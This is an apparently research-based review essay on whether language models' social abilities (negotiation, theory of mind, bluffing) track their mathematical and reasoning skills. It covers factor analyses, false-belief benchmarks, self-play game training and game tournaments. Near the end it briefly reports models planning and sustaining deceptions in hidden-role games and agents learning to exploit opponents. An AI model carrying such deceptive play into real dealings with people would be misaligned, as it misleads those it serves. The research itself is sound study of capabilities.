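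The difference of 0.11 suggests that the categories are only slightly meaningful. They are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the result doesn't cover social skills. Some of the correlations also use as few as five models. Of the 120 possible rankings of five models, five have a correlation of 0.9 or more with any given ranking, so about one random ranking in 24 would appear to agree almost perfectly.

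A 2026 extension of the index replaces the single score with scores on four axes, which are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks carried out independently, and older question-and-answer tests. The four scores predict results left out of the calculation much better than one score does. But only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have results, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The researchers got a single set only after adding assumptions, such as that human experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family will probably improve on the last. None of the four axes is social, which may just reflect the choice of benchmarks.

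### What the batteries leave out

The table lists the benchmarks in four of these analyses. For Krakauer it shows the five used in the main calculation, and for Epoch AI those with the largest weights in the first two components.

| Analysis | Benchmarks | Number with another party |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Mathematics: GSM8K, MATH. Reasoning: LSAT, LegalSupport, bAbI, Dyck, two synthetic reasoning tasks. Knowledge and reading: MMLU, TruthfulQA, WikiFact, OpenbookQA, HellaSwag, NaturalQuestions, BoolQ, QuAC, NarrativeQA. Summaries: XSUM, CNN/DailyMail. Classification: IMDB, RAFT, CivilComments. Bias: BBQ. Language: The Pile, ICE, TwitterAAE, BLiMP | 0 of 27 |
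| Krakauer | Mathematics: GSM8K, MATH. Programming: HumanEval. Knowledge and science: MMLU, GPQA Diamond | 0 of 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Mathematics: AIME 2025. Programming and computer use: LiveCodeBench, SciCode, Terminal Bench. Knowledge and science: GPQA Diamond, MMLU Pro, Humanity's Last Exam. Long documents: AA-LCR. Following instructions: IFBench. Customer service: τ-bench | 1 of 10 |
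| Epoch AI | Mathematics: OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4. Programming: Aider polyglot, SWE-bench Verified, GSO-Bench, WeirdML. Science and reasoning: GPQA Diamond, LiveBench, SimpleBench. Design: CadEval. Games: Balrog, Factorio Learning Environment. Vision: VideoMME, VPCT. Computer and office work: OSWorld, OSUniverse, The Agent Company | 1 of 18 |

Only two of the 60 entries involve another party. In τ-bench, a model deals with a simulated customer, and in The Agent Company, it does office work and can consult simulated colleagues. Both tasks are more like helping someone than bargaining with them.

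Each battery also has at most one such test, as in the worked example after a negotiation test is removed. τ-bench has a loading of 0.82 on the general factor, so the factor explains 67% of its variance. The other 33% could be skill with customers, skill with software or noise. The loading isn't unusually low, since Humanity's Last Exam has a lower one and doesn't involve interacting with anyone.

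The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35) have the largest weights on Epoch's second component. All three test independent work on a computer, but only The Agent Company includes colleagues, so independent computer work explains what they have in common better than a social factor does.

Two other studies include tests that look more social. In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the rankings of 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They excluded larger models from this comparison so that size wouldn't decide the rankings. One benchmark, SIQA, contains questions about why people act as they do and how others will react. Its rank correlation was 0.2 with HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a scene, and 0.058 with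 PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. Two mathematics benchmarks had a correlation of 0.855 with each other.

SIQA's weak correlation with other benchmarks could mean that social understanding is a separate ability in these models, or that SIQA ranks small models unreliably. A second test of social understanding could distinguish the two explanations, because it should correlate strongly with SIQA if the ability is separate and only weakly if SIQA's rankings are unreliable.

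In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including one labelled "social and ethical judgment". Two language models proposed the label after seeing summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. The top tasks for this factor were CivilComments, a test of recognising toxic comments, at 0.38, and the general-knowledge exam MMLU, at 0.33. A loading of 0.38 means that the factor explains 14% of the variance in CivilComments scores, whereas the top loading on the factor for long documents was 0.88. The evidence for the social label is therefore weak, and recognising toxic comments is a very different skill from building a coalition.

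Maimon and colleagues found eight factors using a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, so no general factor could appear above them. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the studies that found only one factor. A different method could give a different number of factors from the same scores.

A better battery would include several tests of each social skill, for example three bargaining games, three persuasion tasks and three coalition-building exercises, alongside tests of mathematics and programming. The formats would also have to vary, because if all the social tests were long conversations and all the others were short questions, a "social" factor might only reflect how well models handle long conversations. With enough tests, researchers could check whether bargaining and persuasion scores vary together, rather than assume that they do.

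### Release dates and computing power

One reason AI models' scores on different skills rise together is that newer models are better than older ones. Suppose a model's release date has a correlation of 0.8 with its mathematics score and 0.8 with its negotiation score, and nothing else connects the two scores. They will still have a correlation of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) across all models, but zero among models released on the same day.

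In this example, the date would explain 64% of the variance on each test, which is within the range of 47% to 72% that it explains across the benchmarks in Krakauer's data. Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and repeated the analysis. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Something besides the date must link performance on these benchmarks, at least among technical and academic tests.

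Computing power is a likely reason that skills vary together in AI models. Two models released in the same week can differ enormously in size and training compute, so subtracting a time trend doesn't remove this difference. In the data from Burnell and colleagues, the logarithm of model size had a correlation of 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often little more than a proxy for scale. The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model in which scale influences several abilities and those abilities influence scores.

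Controlling for scale can also hide evidence of a shared ability. This happens if larger models are better at both mathematics and negotiation because a single ability grows with size. Correlations alone can't show whether this has happened, so researchers need the causal test.

How closely benchmarks agree also depends on the range of models tested. Epoch AI points out that one of its measures, METR's time horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank such different models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. A comparison of social and mathematical skill would likewise be more informative among models of similar age and size, although the smaller differences between them would require more careful measurement.

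A common cause may be enough to forecast one skill from another. If every new model has more computing power and broader training data than the last, mathematics scores will continue to predict negotiation scores even if the two abilities are otherwise unrelated. The prediction will fail when a developer trains a model differently, for example by spending most of its effort on problems with checkable answers.

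After Krakauer subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but much of it follows from the arithmetic. Subtracting a component that weights five tests almost equally leaves remainders that nearly cancel out for each model, so their average correlation has to be around −0.25 if they are similar in size. However, the harder mathematics benchmark, MATH, correlated at 0.59 with the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and the simpler GSM8K correlated at 0.53 with a programming benchmark. Smaller groups of skills can therefore exist beneath a very strong general factor, and social skills might form another such group.

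In Krakauer's data, the general factor also weakened after the appearance in late 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among the newest models. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is at most weak evidence that developers' choices have begun to make abilities vary more independently.

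### Why factors found in people need not apply to models

People share a biology and differ in ways that no designer chose, whereas AI models, as Krakauer notes, are successive attempts by a few companies to beat the previous model, often on the same benchmarks and with overlapping training data. Abilities that go together in people therefore don't necessarily go together in models. For example, Zan and colleagues found that understanding, analysing and summarising a text fell into separate groups among their smaller models, although a person who is good at one of the three is usually good at the others.

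Haznitrama and colleagues found that, on the same task, people mainly had difficulty remembering, while models had trouble using information they were given. They asked 11 people and ten models to look for tokens hidden in boxes, without reopening boxes they knew to be empty. The people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with images.

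The researchers then checked whether the same versions of the tests were hard for both people and models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as closely as people matched one another. For the other eight models, the correlation with the human pattern was near zero or negative. A similar mismatch could occur in negotiation, where a model might calculate the value of an offer correctly but forget that it had promised something else an hour earlier, while a person would be more likely to remember the promise but miscalculate the value.

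The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival way to measure AI abilities, makes a more basic criticism of factor analysis. A skill can appear as a factor only if the models in the sample differ in it. If they all have the skill, or all lack it, it explains none of the variation in their scores. A negotiation factor might therefore be missing from an analysis of weak models, even with ten negotiation tests in the battery, and could appear a year later when some models had learned to negotiate. Human abilities change much more slowly, so psychologists can compare samples taken decades apart. The team also blames changing samples and narrow batteries for the disagreement over whether models have one, two or three factors.

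The team instead defines the abilities in advance. ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", has 18 scales, including reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge, and a written guide for rating problems on each scale. Once enough problems have ratings, the team can measure how a model's success rate falls as the demand for each ability rises, and combine the results into a profile of the model. They can then predict whether the model will solve a new problem by comparing the profile with the problem's ratings.

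The team tested these predictions on 15 models, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on kinds of tasks that were not used to fit them. This is a stricter test than most factor analyses have faced, since a factor that explains past scores well may still fail to predict scores on a new kind of task.

One of the scales is for mind modelling, which is close to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Researchers can use it to study this ability without first having to identify it from correlations. But few existing benchmark problems are suitable for this. The team examined 14 benchmarks and found that none was meant to measure mind modelling or actually required it. The team's success curves for mind modelling are based on about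 340 problems, compared with about 5,800 for knowledge of mathematics and other formal sciences.

The problems also have fixed answers, so they can test whether a model understands why Ana is annoyed, but not whether it can keep her from leaving the coalition. Giving mind modelling its own scale doesn't prove that it is a separate ability. The team put it on the list by definition, and models' levels on it may closely follow their reasoning levels.

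## Whether training in one kind of task improves the others

Researchers have tested whether training in formal reasoning improves performance on social tasks, and whether training on games improves mathematics. So far, training in formal reasoning has helped most with social problems that are really logic puzzles. Training on games has raised mathematics scores, but mainly in small models that hadn't yet learned to answer questions properly.

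### False-belief stories

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story about a false belief. Ana puts an agreement in a drawer and leaves the office. While she is out, Ben moves it to a cupboard. Where will Ana look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know about the move. Someone who answers "the cupboard" has confused Ana's knowledge with their own.

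People also have beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Ana saw Ben through the glass door, but he didn't notice her. She now believes the agreement is in the cupboard, while Ben thinks she believes it is in the drawer. "Where is it?" is a zeroth-order question, "Where does Ana think it is?" is first-order, and "Where does Ben think Ana thinks it is?" is second-order. Each extra person in the chain adds one to the order. In a negotiation, if Ben is bluffing about a rival offer, he needs to judge whether Ana believes him, and Ana may want him to think she does.

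*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models and non-reasoning models from the same developers on three sets of such questions: HiToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. In a typical HiToM story, five people leave a room one after another, and some of them move an object before they go. The questions go up to fourth order and offer about 15 possible hiding places. ToMATO uses conversations between characters played by language models and asks what one character thinks or feels, up to second order. ToMBench has first-order questions about a wider range of mental states, including desires, emotions and intentions.

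The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the plain model's score before the arrow and the reasoning model's after it.

| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
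| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The plain models did better in every ToMATO pairing and in three of the five on HiToM, while the reasoning models did better in every pairing on ToMBench. R1 scored 76% on first-order HiToM questions against V3's 65%, but only 20% on fourth-order questions against V3's 61%. More reasoning also seemed to hurt on HiToM, where the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. The setting made little difference on the other two benchmarks.

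Gong and colleagues conclude that better formal reasoning doesn't fully carry over to theory of mind, which requires distinct abilities. They argue that a model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics, so longer reasoning adds evidence. The model has little to check against in a story about people's beliefs, and longer reasoning can lead it to abandon a correct first answer.

Of these pairs, DeepSeek's R1 and V3 come closest to a causal test of training, because they share a base model and R1 had much more training with verifiable rewards, although their training differed in other ways too. GPT-4o and o3 may differ in many ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Each Qwen pair is a single model with its thinking switched on or off, so comparing the two settings shows the effect of writing out steps rather than the effect of training.

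### Whether the models ran out of room

The HiToM results may instead be due to a limit on answer length. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever they could change the setting. A token is a word or part of a word and averages about four characters in English, so the limit is around 8,000 characters. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. If R1 was still reasoning when it reached the limit, it never gave an answer, and the researchers would have marked the question wrong even if R1 was on the right track.

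Several other results fit this explanation. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above the 55.8% it achieved without thinking. Forcing an answer would help a model that kept running out of tokens before it answered. R1 also improved, from 54.9% to 69.1%, when the researchers removed the list of possible answers. They say the list leads reasoning models to look for reasons to pick an option instead of working out the answer from the story. But checking 15 hiding places also uses tokens. Higher-order questions need longer reasoning too, which would explain why R1's score fell so steeply.

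The evidence isn't conclusive. According to one caption, the original runs had no token limit, and Gong and colleagues don't give the share of answers that were cut off. The same results would also follow if long reasoning really does lead to mistakes. Running R1 again with a limit of 16,000 tokens would be an easy way to find out.

The other two benchmarks support the safer conclusion that the reasoning models' training made little difference on these questions, though it clearly improved their mathematics and programming. The models scored 0.5 to 5.7 points lower on ToMATO and 0.6 to 5.5 points higher on ToMBench.

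### More reliable, but not necessarily more able

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) are more positive about reasoning in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested Anthropic's Claude with its thinking switched on and off. It answered all the standard false-belief questions correctly either way, including the second-order ones. On a longer story with several layers of belief, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

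The difference was larger on 14 questions that the researchers had altered to catch out models that rely on familiar patterns. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes", and the model had to say what he believed was inside. Without thinking, Claude answered shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys, which earned half a mark. Across the 14 questions, Claude's marks add up to 10 with thinking and 7 without, and the gap consists entirely of half marks. De Haan and colleagues infer that Claude already had the ability and that reasoning made it use that ability more reliably. They cite a similar finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that training with verifiable rewards helps models find solutions their base models could already reach, but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning.

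None of the five versions that De Haan and colleagues tested fully solved two of the alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is away. Adu will see the flower as soon as he walks in, but Claude said that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think that the models fail because they can't picture the room. A simpler possibility is that Claude recognised a famous test and gave the usual answer, since it called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning.

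This study was small, with one or a few questions of each type. De Haan and colleagues support it with results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025. On FANToM, one of the benchmarks, a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. GPT-4o did so for 11% of the conversations, R1 for 38% and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, for 44%. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, never got above 2%.

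Another benchmark in the same data, ParaphrasedToMi, shows why a high score on false-belief questions can mislead. It also includes true-belief questions, in which the character knows where the object is. As o3-mini's effort rose from low to high, its score on false-belief questions went from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its score on true-belief questions dropped from 65.5% to 28.5%. The average stayed at 64%. The model hadn't become better at telling who knew what. It had become readier to assume that people were mistaken, which would be an expensive habit in a negotiation. (OpenAI's o1 didn't show this trade-off.)

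### Social puzzles with one right answer

Reasoning models have a much larger advantage in some parts of SocialMaze, a benchmark from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025). Its hardest task is a hidden-role puzzle in which the model plays as one of six players. Over three rounds, each player makes statements such as "Player 3 is the criminal". Investigators always tell the truth, and the criminal may lie. Rumormongers think they are investigators, but their statements are true or false at random. Lunatics wrongly think they are the criminal. The model has to identify the criminal and its own true role, which may not be the one it was told.

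The table shows how DeepSeek's two models scored on all six SocialMaze tasks, along with the average score of human participants. Scores are percentages, with margins of error of up to about 4 points.

| Task | What the model has to do | V3 | R1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles | Identify the criminal and its own role | 30.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 |
| Find the Spy | Spot the player who is describing a different word | 58.6 | 70.2 | 84.4 |
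| Friendship groups | Work out who is friends with whom | 92.4 | 98.6 | Not tested |
| User profile | Infer reviewers' age group and gender | 65.4 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Product rating | Estimate a star rating from reviews, some of them biased | 75.8 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Paper review | Predict whether a conference accepted a paper | 91.4 | 82.0 | 78.0 |

R1's score on hidden roles is more than double V3's. The puzzle has a social theme, but a program generates the statements by fixed rules and checks that exactly one solution fits them. The players have no tone of voice or reputation, and the model can't influence what they say. The task is closer to a proof than to a pay negotiation, so it's not surprising that a model trained on mathematics does well. The friendship task is also a logic puzzle, since its rules state that a friend of a friend is always a friend.

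On the two logic puzzles, reasoning models wrote answers nearly eight times as long as those of plain models, which could have explained why they did better. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the models under matched length limits, and report that the limits didn't explain the advantage.

Results are mixed on the tasks that depend on judging what people write. V3 was better than R1 at predicting the fate of papers, while R1 was better at finding the spy and inferring user profiles. Across all 12 models in the study, GPT-4o scored highest on user profiles, at 79.2%, with o1 close behind at 77.0%. That task is a doubtful test of insight into people, because language models wrote the reviews after being told what age and gender to imitate. A model therefore scores well if it shares those models' stereotypes.

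Xu and colleagues also trained two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, on worked solutions to hidden-role puzzles, then tested them on the other five tasks. Both gained between 9 and 10 points on friendship groups. They gained about 6 points on finding the spy, which is roughly the margin of error, and between 0.4 and 2.4 points on the three tasks based on reviews, which is well within it. A small improvement on those three could have gone undetected. Training on one "social" task clearly helped with friendship groups, which is a logic puzzle, but had little or no visible effect on judgments about people's writing. The more important division may therefore be between deduction and judgment, and the social tasks include both.

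### Learning mathematics from games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in the opposite direction. They trained language models on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a short negotiation game, then tested them on mathematics and science. The models learned through self-play, in the following steps.

1. The program picks a game, and one model plays both sides. An instruction tells it which side it is playing on each turn.
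2. The model writes out its reasoning, followed by a move. The program makes the move and shows the new position to the other side.
3. At the end, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
4. The program compares each side's result with the running average for that side in that game.
5. Training makes the reasoning and moves of a side that beat its average more likely, and those of a side that fell short less likely.
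6. The updated model plays both sides of the next games, so its opponent improves as fast as it does.

The fourth step matters because the sides aren't equal. If $R$ is the result and $b$ is the running average, the training signal is

$$A=R-b,$$

and the program updates the average after each game by replacing $b$ with $0.95b+0.05R$. Suppose the player who starts at noughts and crosses averages 0.3. A win then counts as about 0.7 and a loss as about −1.3, so the model gets less credit for winning from the easier side. When Liu and colleagues left out the separate averages, the models gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and their mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

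The next table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had won.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
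| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for all five models, and none of the games contains a mathematics problem. But the three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that already had further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Base models have learned to predict text but not to answer questions, so a base model may be able to solve a problem and still not state an answer.

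Results from other games suggest that the base models lacked basic habits. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at Pig Dice, a simple dice game that Qwen hadn't practised. It won 0.2% of its games before training and 97.6% after training on noughts and crosses alone. An instruction-tuned model with no practice at the games also won 97.6%. Noughts and crosses teaches little about dice, so the base model was probably failing to give usable moves, and training on any game would have fixed that.

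The same tests provide a rare measurement of transfer from a board game to negotiation. Qwen3-4B-Base won 15.6% of its negotiation games against Gemini. It won 30.5% after training on noughts and crosses, and 39.1% after training on negotiation. Training on a board game with no negotiation in it therefore raised the win rate by about 15 points, compared with 23.5 for negotiation training. The difference of about 9 points may be skill at this particular negotiation game. The other 15 could come largely from learning to follow instructions and finish a train of thought, since the instruction-tuned model won 46.2%.

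The social content of the games also does not seem to matter much for mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.4 on the eight benchmarks after training on Kuhn poker alone, only 1.1 points below its score after training on all three games. The negotiation game is also unusual because SPIRAL scores it as zero-sum, so the two sides have no shared interest in a deal.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the games teach general habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models calculated expected values (averages weighted by probability) in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. They divided a problem into cases, which is useful in bargaining but isn't a social skill, in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions.

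### Rewards for style and murder mysteries

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the same three games but also had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning. A game counts more in training if the model reasons abstractly, for example by listing cases or invoking a general principle, and less if it relies on rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen". The model also gets a bonus if its reasoning deepens and adapts during the game.

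With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 50% to 60% on problems from another, the AMC. These gains amount to only three more correct answers out of 30 on the AIME and four more out of 40 on the AMC. Without the bonus for deepening reasoning, the model solved only one more problem in each than it had before training. GPT-4 also gave higher grades for the style of a good mathematics solution, so the result doesn't show the effect of training on the games alone.

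Feng and colleagues also repeated the SPIRAL training with its published code. Their trained model scored 45% on the AMC problems, below the untrained model's 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which makes their figures less noisy, and the two teams used different hardware. The discrepancy is still a reason for caution about the size of the effect.

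Noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker involve little social reasoning, so a murder mystery game might be a better test. *MARO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had small language models play characters who question one another, gather clues and vote on who the killer is. After each game, the method labels every action by a winning character as good and every action by a losing one as bad. It also balances the numbers of winners and losers in the data so that the model doesn't just learn to play whichever role wins more easily.

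Cai and colleagues report that this training improved social reasoning, and that it also improved mathematics and instruction following. Their results make the first claim doubtful. In the simpler mystery, trained villagers scored higher than untrained ones for interaction, trust and investigation, but they won only 25.6% of games against an untrained killer, compared with 40.7% for untrained villagers. In the more complex mystery, trained villagers won 42.7%, compared with 58.1% for untrained ones. Trained killers did better than untrained ones in the complex mystery and about the same in the simple one. If the villagers became worse at catching the killer, it is hard to credit any improvement in mathematics to better strategic social reasoning. The improvement could come from practice at giving long answers, as in SPIRAL.

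### The problem of uninformative rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that some base models improve at mathematics even when the training rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Such training may only strengthen useful habits the model already has. A gain in mathematics after playing poker therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from poker.

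Liu and colleagues reply that they tried something similar. When their model trained against an opponent that moved at random, its reasoning collapsed and its scores didn't improve. Fixed opponents, including a version of Gemini, helped at first, but less than self-play. They conclude that self-play works because the opponent steadily improves.

This answers only part of the objection. Good play still beats a random opponent more often than bad play does, so the reward isn't random. The comparison with Gemini is also imperfect, because the model lost every game to it early in training, and identical results can't show which moves were better. A more direct control would keep the self-play games but decide each "winner" by tossing a coin. If mathematics scores rose as much as before, the content of the games would be irrelevant. The 8-point gain for Octothinker, which isn't a Qwen model, somewhat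 supports Liu and colleagues, since the objection concerns only some base models.

If the coin-toss version did fail, that would show that playing well teaches something useful for mathematics. To show that the useful part is social, negotiation would also have to help more than a board game of similar length and difficulty. Feng and colleagues trained a separate model on each game. Average scores across the six mathematics benchmarks were 38.2% after negotiation, 38.7% after noughts and crosses and 40.2% after Kuhn poker. These differences are too small to mean much, but they give no sign that negotiation has a special benefit.

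### What remains open for the strongest models

The models in the game experiments have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and even the largest models in the theory-of-mind studies are far less capable than those of late 2026. The small gains for models with earlier training suggest that the strongest models would gain little from noughts and crosses, because their developers have already trained them to reason at length and finish their answers. A different kind of transfer is still possible. A model that can plan a long proof might also be able to plan a long negotiation, but experiments on weak models can't show this because those models can do neither.

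The theory-of-mind results are also only indirect evidence about bargaining, because someone can haggle well by habit without being able to follow four layers of belief.

A proper test would start with four copies of one strong model. One would practise only mathematics, another would practise only bargaining, a third would get random rewards for the same amount of training, and the fourth would get no further training. All four would then face new mathematics problems and several kinds of bargaining, preferably with people. If the copy trained on mathematics bargained better than both the untrained copy and the one with random rewards, that result would support using mathematics scores as a warning of social skill more strongly than correlations alone can. But outside researchers can't run this experiment on a model such as Claude, because they have no access to its base model, and switching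 off its thinking doesn't undo its training.

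## Tournaments in bluffing, hidden-role and auction games

Outside researchers can't retrain the strongest models, but they can have them play against one another. Since 2025, several groups have run large tournaments in games of bluffing, secret roles or bidding. The best evidence for social skill comes from a hidden-role game in which recent models planned deceptions together and kept them up for days of play. In other tournaments, an agent could reach the top of the rankings largely by making legal moves when its opponents didn't. In another, a simple program that kept track of everyone's money beat most of the models at a bluffing game.

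### From rulebook to rating

To turn a game into a benchmark, organisers first put it into text. A program keeps the true state of the game, including the hidden parts, and sends each player a description of what that player is allowed to see. The model replies in a fixed format. In Colonel Blotto, for example, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. A reply must say how many troops go to each battlefield, and the total can't exceed the number the player has. The program checks the reply, updates the game and sends out the next description.

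Organisers also have to decide who plays whom, and having every model play every other is expensive. For the first chess ranking on Game Arena, Google DeepMind and Kaggle's platform, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches between every pair of models. According to Chessdom, the organisers later gave the number as "40+". *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that schedules more matches between models whose order is still uncertain and fewer between a strong model and a weak one. It can also have two models play the same deal or starting position twice with the seats swapped, which removes some of the luck. The system ranked 39 models at ten games for $1.4 million instead of an estimated $3.8 million. Poker accounted for 72.5% of the cost, mainly because each match lasts 100 hands.

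The last step is to rate the models, and many organisers use Elo ratings, as in chess. Only the differences between these ratings are meaningful, so organisers can't use a model's rating of 1,600 among language models to predict how it would do against a person rated 1,600.

A rating also depends on which other players are in the pool. Suppose three programs play rock-paper-scissors against each other, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each wins one of its two games, so they all get the same rating. If nine more scissors programs join, the rock program wins 10 of its 11 games and the paper program wins only 1 of 11, so the rock program gets a much higher rating even though it plays exactly as before.

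TrueSkill, another common system, can also handle teams and games with several players. It estimates each agent's skill and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. New agents usually start at 25 with a standard deviation of about 8.3. A surprising result moves the estimate more than an expected one, and the uncertainty usually shrinks as the agent plays more games. TrueSkill ratings depend on the pool in the same way as Elo ratings.

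Early benchmarks of this kind used short games. In 2024, Duan, Zhang and colleagues published GTBench, a set of tests based on game theory. *CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) lists GTBench's games as having two players, one to ten turns and only a win or a loss as the result. Benchmarks from 2023 based on Avalon and Werewolf, in which players hide their roles, centred on deception and had at least five players, but the players had no money to manage. Newer tournaments are often longer, and some organisers publish complete records of the games, which other researchers can use to find out why an agent won.

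### Illegal moves in MindGames

MindGames was a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report by its organisers and participants, 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. Teams could not change their agents during the final stage. The table shows the four games and the share of final-stage games in which at least one player made an error.

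| Game | Players | What players do | After an illegal move | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Divide troops in secret | One retry, then forfeit | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | Talk, then cooperate with or betray each opponent | The program plays "cooperate" instead | 0% |
| Codenames | 4, in two teams | Give and interpret one-word clues | Immediate forfeit | 38.6% |
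| Secret Mafia | 6 | Find two hidden killers, or hide as one, through talk and votes | One retry, then forfeit, with some moves corrected automatically | 50.3% |

Errors had the largest effect on the Mafia ranking. The top agent in the small-model division made errors in only 4 of its 130 games. Other players made errors in 129 of them, and in 61 another player's error led to a forfeit. Mafia games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game, so there was little time to deceive or unmask anyone. The organisers call this an error-survival confound, because agents may rank highly more for surviving other players' failures than for strategy.

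Forfeits can greatly distort win counts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two agents are equally good at Mafia and each wins half of its completed games, and that a forfeit counts as a win for everyone else at the table. Each agent plays 100 games, and other players forfeit 47 of them. The first agent forfeits 3 games, so it wins 47 by forfeit and 25 of the remaining 50, for a total of 72. The second agent forfeits 33 games, so it wins the same 47 by forfeit but only 10 of the remaining 20, for a total of 57. The 15-win gap comes entirely from the agents' own forfeits, not from a difference in insight into people.

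The figure of 129 games out of 130 is hard to reconcile with the 50.3% in the table. Perhaps only one of them includes moves that the program corrected automatically. The forfeits are firmer evidence, and they alone affected almost half of the top agent's games.

Colonel Blotto produced a much cleaner ranking, and its top three small models made no errors in a combined 446 games. But the players never talk, and a network with 6.8 million parameters, over a thousand times smaller than the leading small language models, won 78.4% of its Blotto games. The prisoner's dilemma includes conversation, and the organisers also consider its ranking fairly reliable. But its perfect record is partly due to garbled replies automatically counting as "cooperate", which could also help an agent that betrays opponents whenever they garble one.

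An 8-billion-parameter model trained on Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames ranked higher across the three games combined than an entry that used GPT-5 with prompts alone. Skill at such games may depend more on specific training than on general ability, as in the "contingent" world that Epoch AI describes. The model may instead have learned about its particular opponents. The organisers warn that many of the trained agents seem to have learned to exploit the players they met.

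Several Mafia teams found it easier to play as killers than as villagers. One team raised its win rate as villagers from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as killers stayed between 88% and 96%. The killers know who is on which side and the villagers don't, so high win rates as killers don't prove great skill at lying. Several teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright.

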